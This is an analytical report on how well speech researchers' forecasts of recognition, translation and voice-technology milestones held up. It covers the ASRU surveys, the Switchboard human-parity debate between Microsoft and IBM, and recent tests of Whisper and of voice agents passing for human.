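# Past forecasts of speech, translation and image recognition milestones and how they fared

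## What counts as a forecast coming true?

From the 1990s to 2016, researchers, inventors and companies predicted when computers would match people at transcribing speech, translating text and identifying what pictures show. Many of those dates have now passed, but checking the forecasts requires deciding what counts as success. The year in which a machine "could transcribe speech", for example, depends on who is speaking, in what room, and whether the machine had to be in actual use.

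In the 1990s, the performance of systems for all three tasks fell sharply when the input differed from what their builders had prepared them for. Speech recognisers were statistical models fitted to recorded examples, and the same sound changes with the sounds around it, the speaker, the room and the microphone. *Survey of the State of the Art in Human Language Technology* (Zue, Cole and Ward, 1997) put the best error rate of 1994 at 7.2 percent for sentences read aloud from business news, but reported that systems recognised only about half the words in telephone conversations. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared machines with human listeners. Replacing a good close-talking microphone with a cheap one raised the machine's error rate from 6.6 to roughly 24 percent, while the error rate of listeners working in committee stayed below 1 percent. In another experiment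 Lippmann describes, people held a conversation and later read out the transcript. The machine's error rate was 52.6 percent on the conversation and 28.8 percent on the reading, though the words were the same.

According to Kay's chapter *Machine Translation* (1997), in the same survey of language technology, the most successful translation systems worked within a narrow sublanguage, such as that of weather reports. Translating arbitrary text required common sense and general knowledge, which nobody had a workable way to supply. In vision, the leading approach of the early 1990s stored pictures of an object and compared new pictures with them almost pixel by pixel. According to Dickinson's *The Evolution of Object Categorization and the Challenge of Image Abstraction*, these systems recognised only the specific objects they had been trained on, and they had trouble with cluttered backgrounds,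 partly hidden objects, and changes in lighting or size.

### Scores and human parity

The usual measure for speech is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the added words (insertions, I) and the missing words (deletions, D), then divides by the number of words spoken, N:

E = 100 × (S + I + D) / N

If someone says "the train to Leeds leaves at nine tonight" and the machine prints "the train to leads at nine or tonight", the machine has substituted "leads" for "Leeds", omitted "leaves" and added "or". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5 percent. The measure weights every word equally, so printing "five" for "nine" counts the same as printing "a" for "the", even though the wrong time could mislead a passenger.

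An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what material the system was tested on. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test material with an agreed way of scoring, so that different groups can compare their systems. Zue and colleagues recall that researchers in the mid-1980s still tested on recordings they had collected themselves, and that comparing results was very difficult. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on set topics, later became the standard hard test for English speech recognition.

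Human parity is a claim that a system scores as well as people on a stated test. The human score it relies on can be uncertain. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the long-cited 4 percent human error rate on Switchboard to a "personal communication". They therefore added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm. The professionals' error rate was 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. The Microsoft system's error rates were 5.8 and 11.0 percent, and the team declared parity, though the system would have fallen short of the old 4 percent figure on Switchboard.

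Translation has no single correct answer to count errors against. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) asked bilingual judges to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately each translation conveyed the meaning of the original. The researchers defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. A system that meets this definition may still make mistakes, and they warn that parity on one test set does not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages. Parity is also easier to declare when the set of ratings is small or noisy, because such a set is less likely to reveal a real difference.

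### Three kinds of forecast

A milestone is a described machine ability to which forecasters attach a date or a probability. Many speech milestones come from the ASRU surveys, which the speech researcher Roger Moore began in 1997 among people attending a workshop on automatic speech recognition. Respondents wrote a year beside each statement, or an "X" for never. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) gives mean dates, but a median is safer because extreme answers affect it less. The mean 1997 answer for when machines would match the average human transcriber was 2046, but at least one respondent had written 3001. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) later reported that the median forecast, the date with half of the answers before it and half after, was 2020. Some surveys ask about probabilities instead, for instance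 how many years it will take until a task has an even chance of being feasible. Analysts can combine the answers into one probability curve, and the median forecast is the date at which the curve reaches 50 percent.

Some forecasts concern a score on a benchmark, such as the year in which a machine will make no more errors than professionals on Switchboard. Others concern reliable performance in ordinary conditions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a survey of machine learning researchers, included the milestone of transcribing speech in a variety of accents and a noisy environment as well as a typical person can. Still others concern how commonly people use the technology. One ASRU statement read "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", and even a perfect recogniser would not make it true if people preferred to type. Moore reports that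 many participants in the 1997 workshop firmly believed that dictation software would be available on most personal computers, but wondered how many people would choose to use it.

The three do not have to happen in order. A system can come into common use before it is reliable if the people who choose it are not the ones who have to talk to it. Lippmann notes that many researchers expected recognisers to become commonplace only once they approached human performance in everyday listening. But the 1997 participants also thought that companies would put speech recognition on their telephone lines to cut costs, perhaps without giving callers a choice.

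Whether an advance came earlier or later than forecast can depend on the standard used. In 1997 the median respondent expected machines to match the average transcriber's accuracy in 2020. If Microsoft's 2016 result on the Switchboard test counts, that happened four years early. But in 2021 the median answer among a later group of only 21 respondents was 2030, so most of them evidently did not think that one test was enough. The 1997 respondents also expected automatic airline booking by voice to be the norm by 2007. The 2021 median for that milestone was also 2030, so the later respondents judged the forecast to be at least 14 years late already.

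That disagreement is about resolution, the judgement of whether and when a milestone has been met. A lenient reading accepts success on one standard test, while a strict reading requires success across the speakers, texts, images and conditions that the wording covers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who scored his own forecasts, had given "Speech recognition essentially solved" a 60 percent chance. He marked it false because speech recognition was not "human-level" in a broad sense, though a lenient judge could have marked it true.

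In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts told respondents to count a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded lab would need under a year to get a machine to do it, whether or not the lab would choose to. A task could meet that definition before anyone had built a system to do it, so a public demonstration shows only the latest year in which the task could have become feasible.

### Measuring the error

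The signed error of a forecast is the forecast year minus the actual year, so a positive error means that progress came sooner than forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts one milestone for 2015 and another for 2020, and they arrive in 2010 and 2025. The errors are +5 and −5, which average to zero. That average correctly shows that the forecasts were not too early or too late overall, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because each was off by five years.

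Probability forecasts need another measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives one milestone an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2020 and another a 30 percent chance, and only the first arrives. The differences are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is the average of the squares, 0.065. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

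A Brier score does not show whether forecasters expected progress too soon or too late, because both errors can produce the same score. Levermore (2023) tested for such a bias in the 2016 survey, where the experts' forecasts scored 0.21. Recalculating as if the experts had expected everything later by a factor of 1.5 gave 0.26, and sooner by the same factor gave 0.29. Both scores are worse, so the forecasts had no large bias in either direction. However, the test pooled all the survey's narrow tasks, including games and robotics, so it could have hidden a bias in speech or translation alone.

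Answers of "never" are harder to handle because they give no year to subtract. A mean of the dated answers covers only the respondents who expected the event to happen. In 2003, 47 percent of ASRU respondents thought that people would never create most of their text by speech, and the mean date among the others was 2033. Moore and Marxer count each "never" as later than any date, which moves the median answer to 2100. Another statement was that people would become so hoarse from talking to computers that they would buy keyboards as an alternative. The mean date for that was 2030, but 79 percent had answered "never", so the median answer was "never".

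Leaving out milestones that are still open causes a similar distortion. Suppose four milestones were all forecast for 2020. Two arrive in 2016 and 2018, and two remain unmet at the end of 2026. The two that arrived have an average error of +3 years, which makes the forecasters look too cautious. The other two already have errors of −6 or worse, and including them lowers the average to −1.5 at best. Distant forecasts add to the distortion because a milestone forecast for 2050 can already have arrived early but can't be counted as late until 2050 has passed. Counting only the errors known so far therefore makes forecasters look too cautious.

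One remedy is to pick a date and compare how many milestones were forecast to happen by then with how many did. Levermore also did this, and judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened.

### What would show systematic underestimation

Forecasters systematically underestimated progress if milestones mostly arrived earlier than forecast across different tasks, periods and groups of forecasters, with what counts as reaching each milestone fixed beforehand. A few early arrivals don't show this, because if forecasters give dates by which they think a milestone has a 50 percent chance of being reached, and judge the odds well, about half of the milestones should come early. With ten independent forecasts, seven or more milestones would come early by chance about 17 percent of the time. Small errors are also weak evidence, since Moore found that respondents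 favour round years. When most people choose between 2020 and 2030, an error of two years may be due more to rounding than to their judgement.

Forecasts about these tasks are also far from independent. A single new method can speed up speech, translation and vision together, so a dozen milestones that arrive early for that one reason are closer to one surprise than to twelve. Testing for bias therefore requires forecasts from several periods. It also requires several groups of forecasters, because people at one workshop share their information and their mood. Even a fairly large sample may not settle whether forecasts are biased. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a directional bias.

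It matters most to fix how a forecast is read before checking whether it came true. The translation milestone in the 2016 survey covers most types of text and most popular languages, and sets the standard at a fluent bilingual with no skill in translating. Someone hoping to show that experts were too cautious could count the milestone as met by Hassan and colleagues' 2018 result, which covered news translated from Chinese into English, while someone hoping to show that they were too optimistic could insist that it also requires poetry. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise assessors to extract the most reasonable testable version of a prediction before checking its truth, and warn them against weakening versions they dislike or strengthening versions they favour.

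Forecasts of benchmark scores also need to be judged separately from forecasts of common use. If benchmark scores rose faster than forecast but common use came later than forecast, it would be wrong to say that forecasters had underestimated progress in general. They would have underestimated how long it takes for a laboratory result to lead to common use.

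## What did speech researchers expect between 1997 and 2021?

Speech researchers responded to many of the same statements in five ASRU surveys over 24 years, so their answers show how expectations changed and let us check the dates they predicted. Moore gave the first questionnaire to the 180 people at a workshop in Santa Barbara, California, in 1997, and 81 returned it. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program for dictating continuous speech, had gone on sale that April, and IBM had followed with a competitor in June.

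The answers were nevertheless surprisingly negative. Moore presented them before the workshop ended, and after a lively discussion of how funding agencies might react, the attendees agreed not to publish them. They did not appear until 2005, with the results of a second survey.

Each later survey kept the original twelve statements and all but the last added new ones. The 2003 survey had eight more, six of them based on predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The organisers added six about mobile phones in 2009 and four about robots, translation, web search and neural networks in 2015, which made thirty. Moore and Marxer pool the answers to the original twelve as follows:

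| Survey | Respondents | Overall median | Years ahead | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

### How a forecast recedes

One of the twelve statements was that voice control in cars would become as common as intermittent wipers, power windows or power door locks. In 1997 the median forecast for this was 2007. In 2003 it was 2012, in 2009 it was 2020, in 2015 it was 2025 and in 2021 it was 2030. The expected wait was therefore ten years in 1997 and still nine years in 2021.

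Between 1997 and 2003, the overall median forecast moved ten years later while six years passed, so it was four years further away. By 2009 it was another two years further away. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was generally no nearer than it had been twelve years before.

Speech researchers became more optimistic between 2009 and 2015. The median forecast date moved three years earlier while six years passed, so the expected wait shrank by nine years. Moore and Marxer suggest that this optimism came from Apple's launch of its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In a 2013 talk recorded by SuperLectures, a company researcher said that four years earlier they would not have believed that mainstream users would really start using speech technology.

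In the next survey, the predicted milestones were only one year closer. Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism, but that description rests more on the fall in "never" answers than on the median dates.

Two of the twelve statements attracted most of the "never" answers, one saying there would be no more need for speech research and the other about people becoming hoarse from talking to computers. Without those two, the average "never" shares in the five surveys would have been about 8, 13, 17, 8 and 0.5 percent. The trend is the same, but even in 2009, when respondents were most pessimistic, about five in six answers on the ten more serious statements gave a date.

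Moore saw evidence that the dates receded because respondents habitually placed most hard challenges a fixed distance into the future. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for another 25. But a receding forecast can also be reasonable. Suppose a milestone depends on a breakthrough that has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has arrived passes 50 percent in the fourteenth year. If six years pass without the breakthrough, a forecaster who still believes the 5 percent figure should again name a date about fourteen years away. The receding dates therefore don't show by themselves that the respondents reasoned badly, although the earlier dates were too early if the later respondents were right that the milestones were still to come.

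### The original twelve statements

These are the median forecasts for the twelve statements, with the wording shortened:

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation on most new PCs | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Most automated phone lines accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| TV captioning automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
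| Voice recognition common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Airline booking by voice the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Ten-minute phone call with an undetected machine | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Voice control in cars as common as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| No more need for speech research | Never | Never | Never | Never | 2100 |
| Hoarseness a leading cause of absence from work | Never | Never | Never | Never | 2070 |
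| Public proceedings transcribed automatically | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Court rejects a recording because the voice may be a computer's | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Accuracy equal to the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |

The 1997 median forecasts had nine of the twelve milestones happening by the end of 2020. In the 2021 survey, only dictation on new PCs had a median date before 2021, and only speech on automated phone lines had a median of 2021. Later researchers judged the 1997 forecasts much too hopeful, although the organisers had kept them from funders because they were too gloomy.

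That judgement is strict, and this matters most for accuracy equal to the average human transcriber's. The median forecast for this milestone moved from 2020 to 2035 between 1997 and 2009, and later dropped to 2030. Some respondents in 2015 pointed out that companies were already claiming human-level performance on particular tasks, but the median stayed at 2030 even after Microsoft's 2016 result.

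How far off the 1997 forecast for dictation on most new PCs was depends on how the milestone is read. The median respondent in 1997 thought it would take three years, and no one answered "never". In 2021 the median answer was 2020, which would make the first forecast twenty years too early. But Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in January 2007, had dictation built in, as did later versions of Windows. On a lenient reading, the milestone was reached in about 2007 and the forecast was seven years too early, because the statement required only that the software be on the machine, however few people used it.

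Voice recognition in the home also came later than the 1997 respondents expected. Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, went on general sale in June 2015, according to Moore's timeline in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Even if voice recognition counts as commonly available at home from that date, their median forecast of 2007 was eight years too early. Moore and Marxer write that respondents in 2021 acknowledged it as a reality, although their median answer was 2022.

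The airline statement failed for a different reason. In 1997, only 5 percent of respondents thought that booking flights by voice over the telephone would never be the norm, but by 2015 the figure was 41 percent. Respondents told Moore and Marxer that websites were a more user-friendly way to book. The statement was about how people would book flights, so it could fail even though speech recognition had not got worse. The 2021 respondents were more hopeful again, and only one answered "never".

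The outcome for cars depends on whether one counts new cars or all cars on the road, which the wording leaves unclear. Drivers can now give spoken commands to many new cars, or to a phone connected to the dashboard, but nearly every car, old or new, has intermittent wipers.

### A ten-minute call with a machine

Only one of the ten original statements with a dated median in every survey had an earlier median in 2021 than in 1997. It described a telephone conversation of more than ten minutes with an automatic system "without realising it isn't human". The median was 2050 in each of the first three surveys, and about a third of respondents answered "never" each time. It moved to 2035 in the 2015 survey, when 5 percent answered "never", and to 2030 in the 2021 survey, when nobody did. Moore and Marxer attributed the change to large language models and to synthetic voices good enough to imitate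 real people.

For AI, passing for human is now a bigger obstacle than holding a conversation by telephone. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes an experiment in which AI agents discussed defence spending or aid to the poor with about 4,300 American adults in live calls. In written chat, judges choosing between the language model GPT-4.5 and a person picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, but speech gives a listener many more clues.

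For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between people and nine speech systems, and asked listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7 and 31 percent of the time, and real people to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems scored this low even though the researchers had evened out the pauses and removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine. The systems mostly followed the conversation well, but their rhythm and emphasis were too regular, and they left out breaths and "ums". But these listeners were looking for machines, while the person on the telephone in the ASRU statement might have no reason to suspect one.

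Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) came closer to that situation in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*. They put 200 people into video calls with AI agents without telling them that the other party was artificial. The calls contained about 13 minutes of speech on average. Afterwards, 80.5 percent of participants said they had realised within ten seconds, and two people (1 percent) said they had never realised. A phone call would have hidden some of the clues, since two of the three that participants mentioned most often were unnatural movement and facial expression. It would not have hidden the delay before the agents replied, which averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with the quarter of a second or so that people usually leave. The answers may exaggerate how quickly people noticed, because the question about how long it took revealed that they had been talking to an AI.

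Newer systems do better over short periods. Tavus, a company that makes video agents, announced in 2026 that 48 percent of people had taken its Griffin model for a real person. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026) reports that the model fooled 26 of 54 people in one-minute calls, compared with 2.4 percent for the company's previous system. The test was small and run by the company that sells the product, but the improvement is very large.

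Ten-minute conversations pose a different problem from one-minute conversations for models that listen and speak at the same time. These models can interrupt and murmur agreement as people do, but they keep producing output even while they listen, so their memory fills within minutes. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. Three keep the whole conversation and ran out of memory after about 5, 11 and 17.5 minutes. The other two keep only the last four minutes, and they began to repeat themselves, go silent or produce gibberish. In one example, the model was repeating a phrase after six minutes, silent after nine and producing nonsense after thirteen.

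Kim and colleagues suspected that the two models produced gibberish because they depended on the first entry in their memory, which was always present in training but which the models discarded once the memory was full. Keeping that entry stopped the gibberish in every run, with no retraining. Some runs still had long silences, so the models still couldn't hold a convincing hour-long conversation.

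The milestone may already have been reached on a lenient reading, because the statement requires only that such a call "is possible", and two of Barrington and colleagues' participants never noticed. If the statement means that an unsuspecting person would usually be fooled for ten minutes, none of these tests meets it. The 2030 forecast is therefore still open. The earlier forecast of 2050 looks much too late, though confirming that would require a modest extension of what Tavus reports.

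### Underestimating a change of method

The 2003 survey also included two statements about how speech recognisers would work. At the time, as Bellegarda and Monz (2015) set out, a recogniser looked for the sequence of words W that best explained the recorded sound A, by maximising

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of hearing that sound if someone had spoken those words. Recognisers usually calculated it with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly parts of sounds, each with its own probabilities of producing different acoustic patterns. The second term is the probability of the words themselves, usually estimated from n-grams, which are counts of how often short runs of words occur in text. These let a recogniser choose "I ate ice cream" over "I ate I scream" when the two sound alike.

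In the 2003 survey, 41 percent of respondents said most recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and the median predicted date was 2040. For n-grams, 47 percent answered "never" and the median was 2100. In 2015 the medians were 2025 for hidden Markov models and 2030 for n-grams, and only 9 percent answered "never" to either question. In 2021 the medians were the same and nobody answered "never".

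Neural networks have taken over the jobs once done by hidden Markov models and n-grams. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, uses a single network to turn sound into text. It is hard to say exactly when most systems had changed, because old ones stay in service for years. If the 2021 medians are about right, the 2003 forecasts placed the change 15 years too late for hidden Markov models and 70 years too late for n-grams.

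The 2003 respondents expected their methods to last much longer than they did, and voice products to spread sooner than they did. The median respondent also thought that machines would match the average transcriber in 2030, and that most recognisers would stop using hidden Markov models ten years after that. Many of them therefore seem to have expected steady improvement of the existing methods to bring human-level accuracy.

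Speech researchers may have overcorrected a little. They were first asked in 2015 when deep neural networks would replace all the major components of speech systems, and their median answer was 2022. In 2021 the median answer was 2025.

### Phones, answering machines and virtual clerks

Some of the statements added in 2009 are about what phones can do, and others are about how people use them. The median respondent in 2009 expected all mobile devices to have speech recognition built in by 2019, and in 2021 the median was 2025. Respondents in both 2009 and 2015 expected most searches on mobile phones to be done by speech in 2025, but in 2021 the median was 2042. The median date for speech to replace text-based web search moved from 2061 in the 2015 survey to 2050 in the 2021 survey.

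Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *What Ordinary People Think*, found that the public was more optimistic than the experts about speech technology, but that most people still preferred typing. They named accuracy, privacy and internet access as the main obstacles. Better recognition removes the accuracy problem, but people in an open-plan office or on a train may still not want to speak their searches aloud.

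The statement about answering machines fits recent developments better. It describes telephones answered by a machine that talks to callers to find out what they want and how urgent it is. The median forecast was 2015 in the 2003 survey and 2030 in the 2021 survey. Businesses now use such systems. According to *AI Customer Service* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, the company Upfirst analysed more than 450,000 calls answered by 503 AI receptionists. One company's calls don't show how common these receptionists are. If the statement means that a machine answers most telephones, it remains unmet.

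Another statement says that most routine business will take place between a person and a virtual personality with an animated human face. The forecast date moved from 2043 in 2003 to 2070 in 2021, although the share answering "never" fell from 25 to 5 percent. Voice agents without a face already do some of this work. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and the applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. This is strong evidence that a voice agent can carry out a real business task at scale, but weak evidence about *most* routine business, much of which people do on websites without talking to anyone.

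### How much weight the answers can bear

The 2021 results need the most caution. There were 21 respondents, so each accounts for almost 5 percentage points, and the fall in "never" answers to the airline statement, from 41 to 5 percent, left one person giving that answer. The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. The online workshop had many attendees, but Moore and Marxer found it surprisingly hard to get them to take part in the survey. Of those who did, 62 percent gave their names, compared with 11 percent in 2015. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Even the first two surveys had replies from slightly less than half of attendees. Each survey also reached a different group, so the median could change without anyone changing their mind.

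Respondents also favored round years, which makes the dates less precise. Answers bunched at 2050 in every survey from 1997 to 2015, which may partly explain why the forecast for the ten-minute call didn't change for so long. In 2021, five of the original twelve statements had a median of exactly 2030, by which respondents may have meant little more than "in ten years or so".

Some respondents read the statements differently from others. For example, Kurzweil predicted that pocket-sized listening machines for people with impaired hearing would be commonly available. The median answer in 2015 was 2025, but one respondent wrote 1970, presumably thinking of an ordinary hearing aid. Most of the others must have had a more capable device in mind. Other answers may have been jokes, such as the year 10000 for when speech research would no longer be needed.

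Moore and Marxer list the 1997 forecast for automatic television captions as 2010, but misprint the gap as 3 years instead of 13. Their 2016 paper contains the same error. Anyone who relied on the printed gap would conclude that researchers had thought captions were almost ready, and would overstate the later delay by ten years.

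## When did machines transcribe speech as well as people?

In 1997, when speech researchers gave their first forecasts, machines were behind people on every kind of recording. Lippmann compared the lowest published error rates of machines and people on material ranging from spoken digits to telephone conversations. The machines often made more than ten times as many errors:

| Recordings | Machines | People |
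|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Sentences for querying a naval database, read aloud | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news read aloud, with car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Switchboard telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

Even these figures overstate how well the machines did, because no single recogniser could have achieved all the scores. The recogniser that performed best in car noise had to adapt to a sample of the noise first. Without that step, machine error rates exceeded 40 percent.

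People did better than machines even when they could not guess words from context. Listeners who heard random words slotted into a fixed sentence got 2 percent of them wrong, while a recogniser that treated all 1,000 words in its vocabulary as equally likely got 17 percent wrong. Lippmann concluded that people were better at hearing the sounds themselves.

Lippmann also explains where the 4 percent human error rate on Switchboard came from. Court reporters and temporary staff had typed up the calls, and linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words of their work by replaying both sides of the conversation, examining the sound waves and voting on difficult passages. They found an average error rate of 4 percent in the original transcripts. The figure therefore had a sensible basis, although Lippmann received it privately and it came from different calls than the ones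 Microsoft later used.

### Parity on Switchboard

The first recognisers tested on Switchboard had error rates near 67 percent, and by 1996 the best were still at about 40 percent. Progress was slow for the next decade and a half. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) puts the error rates of leading recognisers in 2005 at around 20 to 30 percent. Saon, Kurata and colleagues recall in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that the rate on Switchboard had been 14 percent "just a few years ago" before it dropped to 8.0, 6.6 and then 5.8 percent. Going from about 40 to 14 percent took more than a decade and removed about two-thirds of the errors, while the drop to 5.8 percent removed almost three-fifths of the remainder in a few years.

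The improvement came from neural networks. Xiong and colleagues point out that researchers had long known the basic designs, but that these had only recently become the best models for speech. The Microsoft system combined several networks that identified sounds with others that judged which word sequences were likely.

Microsoft measured a human error rate of 5.9 percent by having one professional type each transcript and a second listen again and correct it. They heard the same short clips as the machine, each with only one side of the conversation. Separating the voices made the task easier, but the transcribers couldn't hear what the other speaker had just said. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier human error rates on similar calls of 4.1 to 4.5 percent when people transcribed with extreme care, and 9.6 percent when they worked quickly.

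IBM challenged the parity claim in 2017 with its own measurement of human accuracy. Saon and colleagues had three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, transcribe the same test calls, and a senior colleague checked the results. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech, and the transcribers listened three or four times. The table compares their error rates with Microsoft's. CallHome is the companion set of calls between friends and relatives, and the averages are calculated from the three transcribers' scores.

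| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcribers, average before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM's transcribers, average after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues compared their machine with the best transcriber and concluded that it had not reached parity on either set. But the ASRU statement was about the *average* transcriber. By that standard the Switchboard result is close to a tie, since IBM's system made slightly fewer errors than its transcribers did before checking and slightly more than they did after it. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) notes that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, whereas Microsoft's did not. People may take more care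 than usual when they know their accuracy is being measured.

The CallHome results weaken the parity claim much more. All three of IBM's transcribers made fewer errors than both machines, even before anyone had checked their transcripts. Saon and colleagues think Microsoft's transcribers did so much worse on these calls mainly because they left out more words.

The machines also had an advantage on Switchboard that they lacked on CallHome, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues write that their models were very good at memorising the speech patterns of people they had been trained on. Nearly all the training calls were also between strangers, who speak more formally than friends do. So the machines lost more accuracy than people did when the voices and style of conversation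 were unfamiliar.

In August 2017, Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, matching IBM's best human transcriber. Its researchers considered the wider task unfinished. The project's web page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls parity "a moving target" and lists harder cases, including meetings, conversations between people who know each other, and distant microphones.

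### Why researchers in 2021 still said 2030

Research published after the parity claim gave the 2021 ASRU respondents good reasons to keep the milestone at 2030. In *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019), IBM researchers tested people and machines on news broadcasts, another standard test, and again found a significant gap, so the machines' near-parity on telephone calls had not carried over.

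*WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020) argues that people overestimated speech recognition because they mostly encountered it when talking to machines. People who know they are talking to a machine use a narrower range of words than they do with another person, and their speech also sounds different. The paper cites a program that could tell from acoustics alone, with 81 percent accuracy, whether someone was talking to a person or a chatbot. A recogniser can therefore work well in a voice assistant and still do badly on a recording of two people chatting.

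Conversations recorded from across a room were harder still. In CHiME-6, a 2020 competition, teams had to transcribe 20 dinner parties from distant microphones, with guests talking over one another. According to Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), most teams had error rates above 50 percent when their systems also had to work out who was speaking and when. That is worse than the 43 percent on Switchboard in Lippmann's comparison, though dinner parties are a much harder test.

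Engineers who built commercial products had noticed the same problem. In 2021, the year of the last ASRU survey, Google researchers Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues wrote in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that even systems with impressive benchmark results struggled to generalise across different uses.

The 2030 forecast was therefore reasonable for respondents who had this wider range of speech in mind. They also answered before OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, so they could not have known how well a recogniser trained on far more speech would transcribe noisy speech.

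### Listening tests since 2024

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native speakers of British English with two speech recognisers, Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0. The recordings contained either pub noise or a static hiss shaped to resemble speech, at several volumes. In some recordings, the speaker wore a cotton face mask. The sentences came without context, and earlier words gave little help in predicting later ones.

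Human listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the default version of Whisper. But the largest version, Whisper large-v3, beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it equalled them. This nearly reverses Lippmann's findings, in which people were furthest ahead in noise and kept their lead when they had little context.

Much of the improvement probably came from more training data. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Meta trained wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours (40 days) of English. The default Whisper was trained on more than 75 years of speech, and the version that beat the listeners on more than 500 years. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

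Other tests in noise have had more mixed results. Clinics use the QuickSIN test to measure how well people follow sentences against a babble of voices. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that modern recognisers score from normal to mildly impaired on it compared with human listeners. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024), Whisper was at least as accurate as the human listeners, but the three other recognisers were not. Whisper's answers differed a good deal from the listeners' answers, especially in louder noise.

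In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) compared Whisper with human listeners on Arabic sentences heard against the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. In the loudest noise, Whisper's accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 60 percent for sighted listeners with normal hearing, 85 percent for blind listeners and 25 percent for people with hearing loss. Whether Whisper matched human accuracy therefore depended heavily on which group it was compared with.

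The comparison with sighted listeners is less reliable because Aldholmi's figures are inconsistent. In the loudest noise, Aldholmi gives sighted listeners an overall error rate of 40 percent, but separate rates of 32 percent for commands and 18 percent for questions, which can't combine to give 40. On the separate figures, Whisper did slightly better than the sighted listeners, with 25 and 20 percent. The safest reading is that the two were about level, which agrees with Aldholmi's finding of no statistically significant difference between them.

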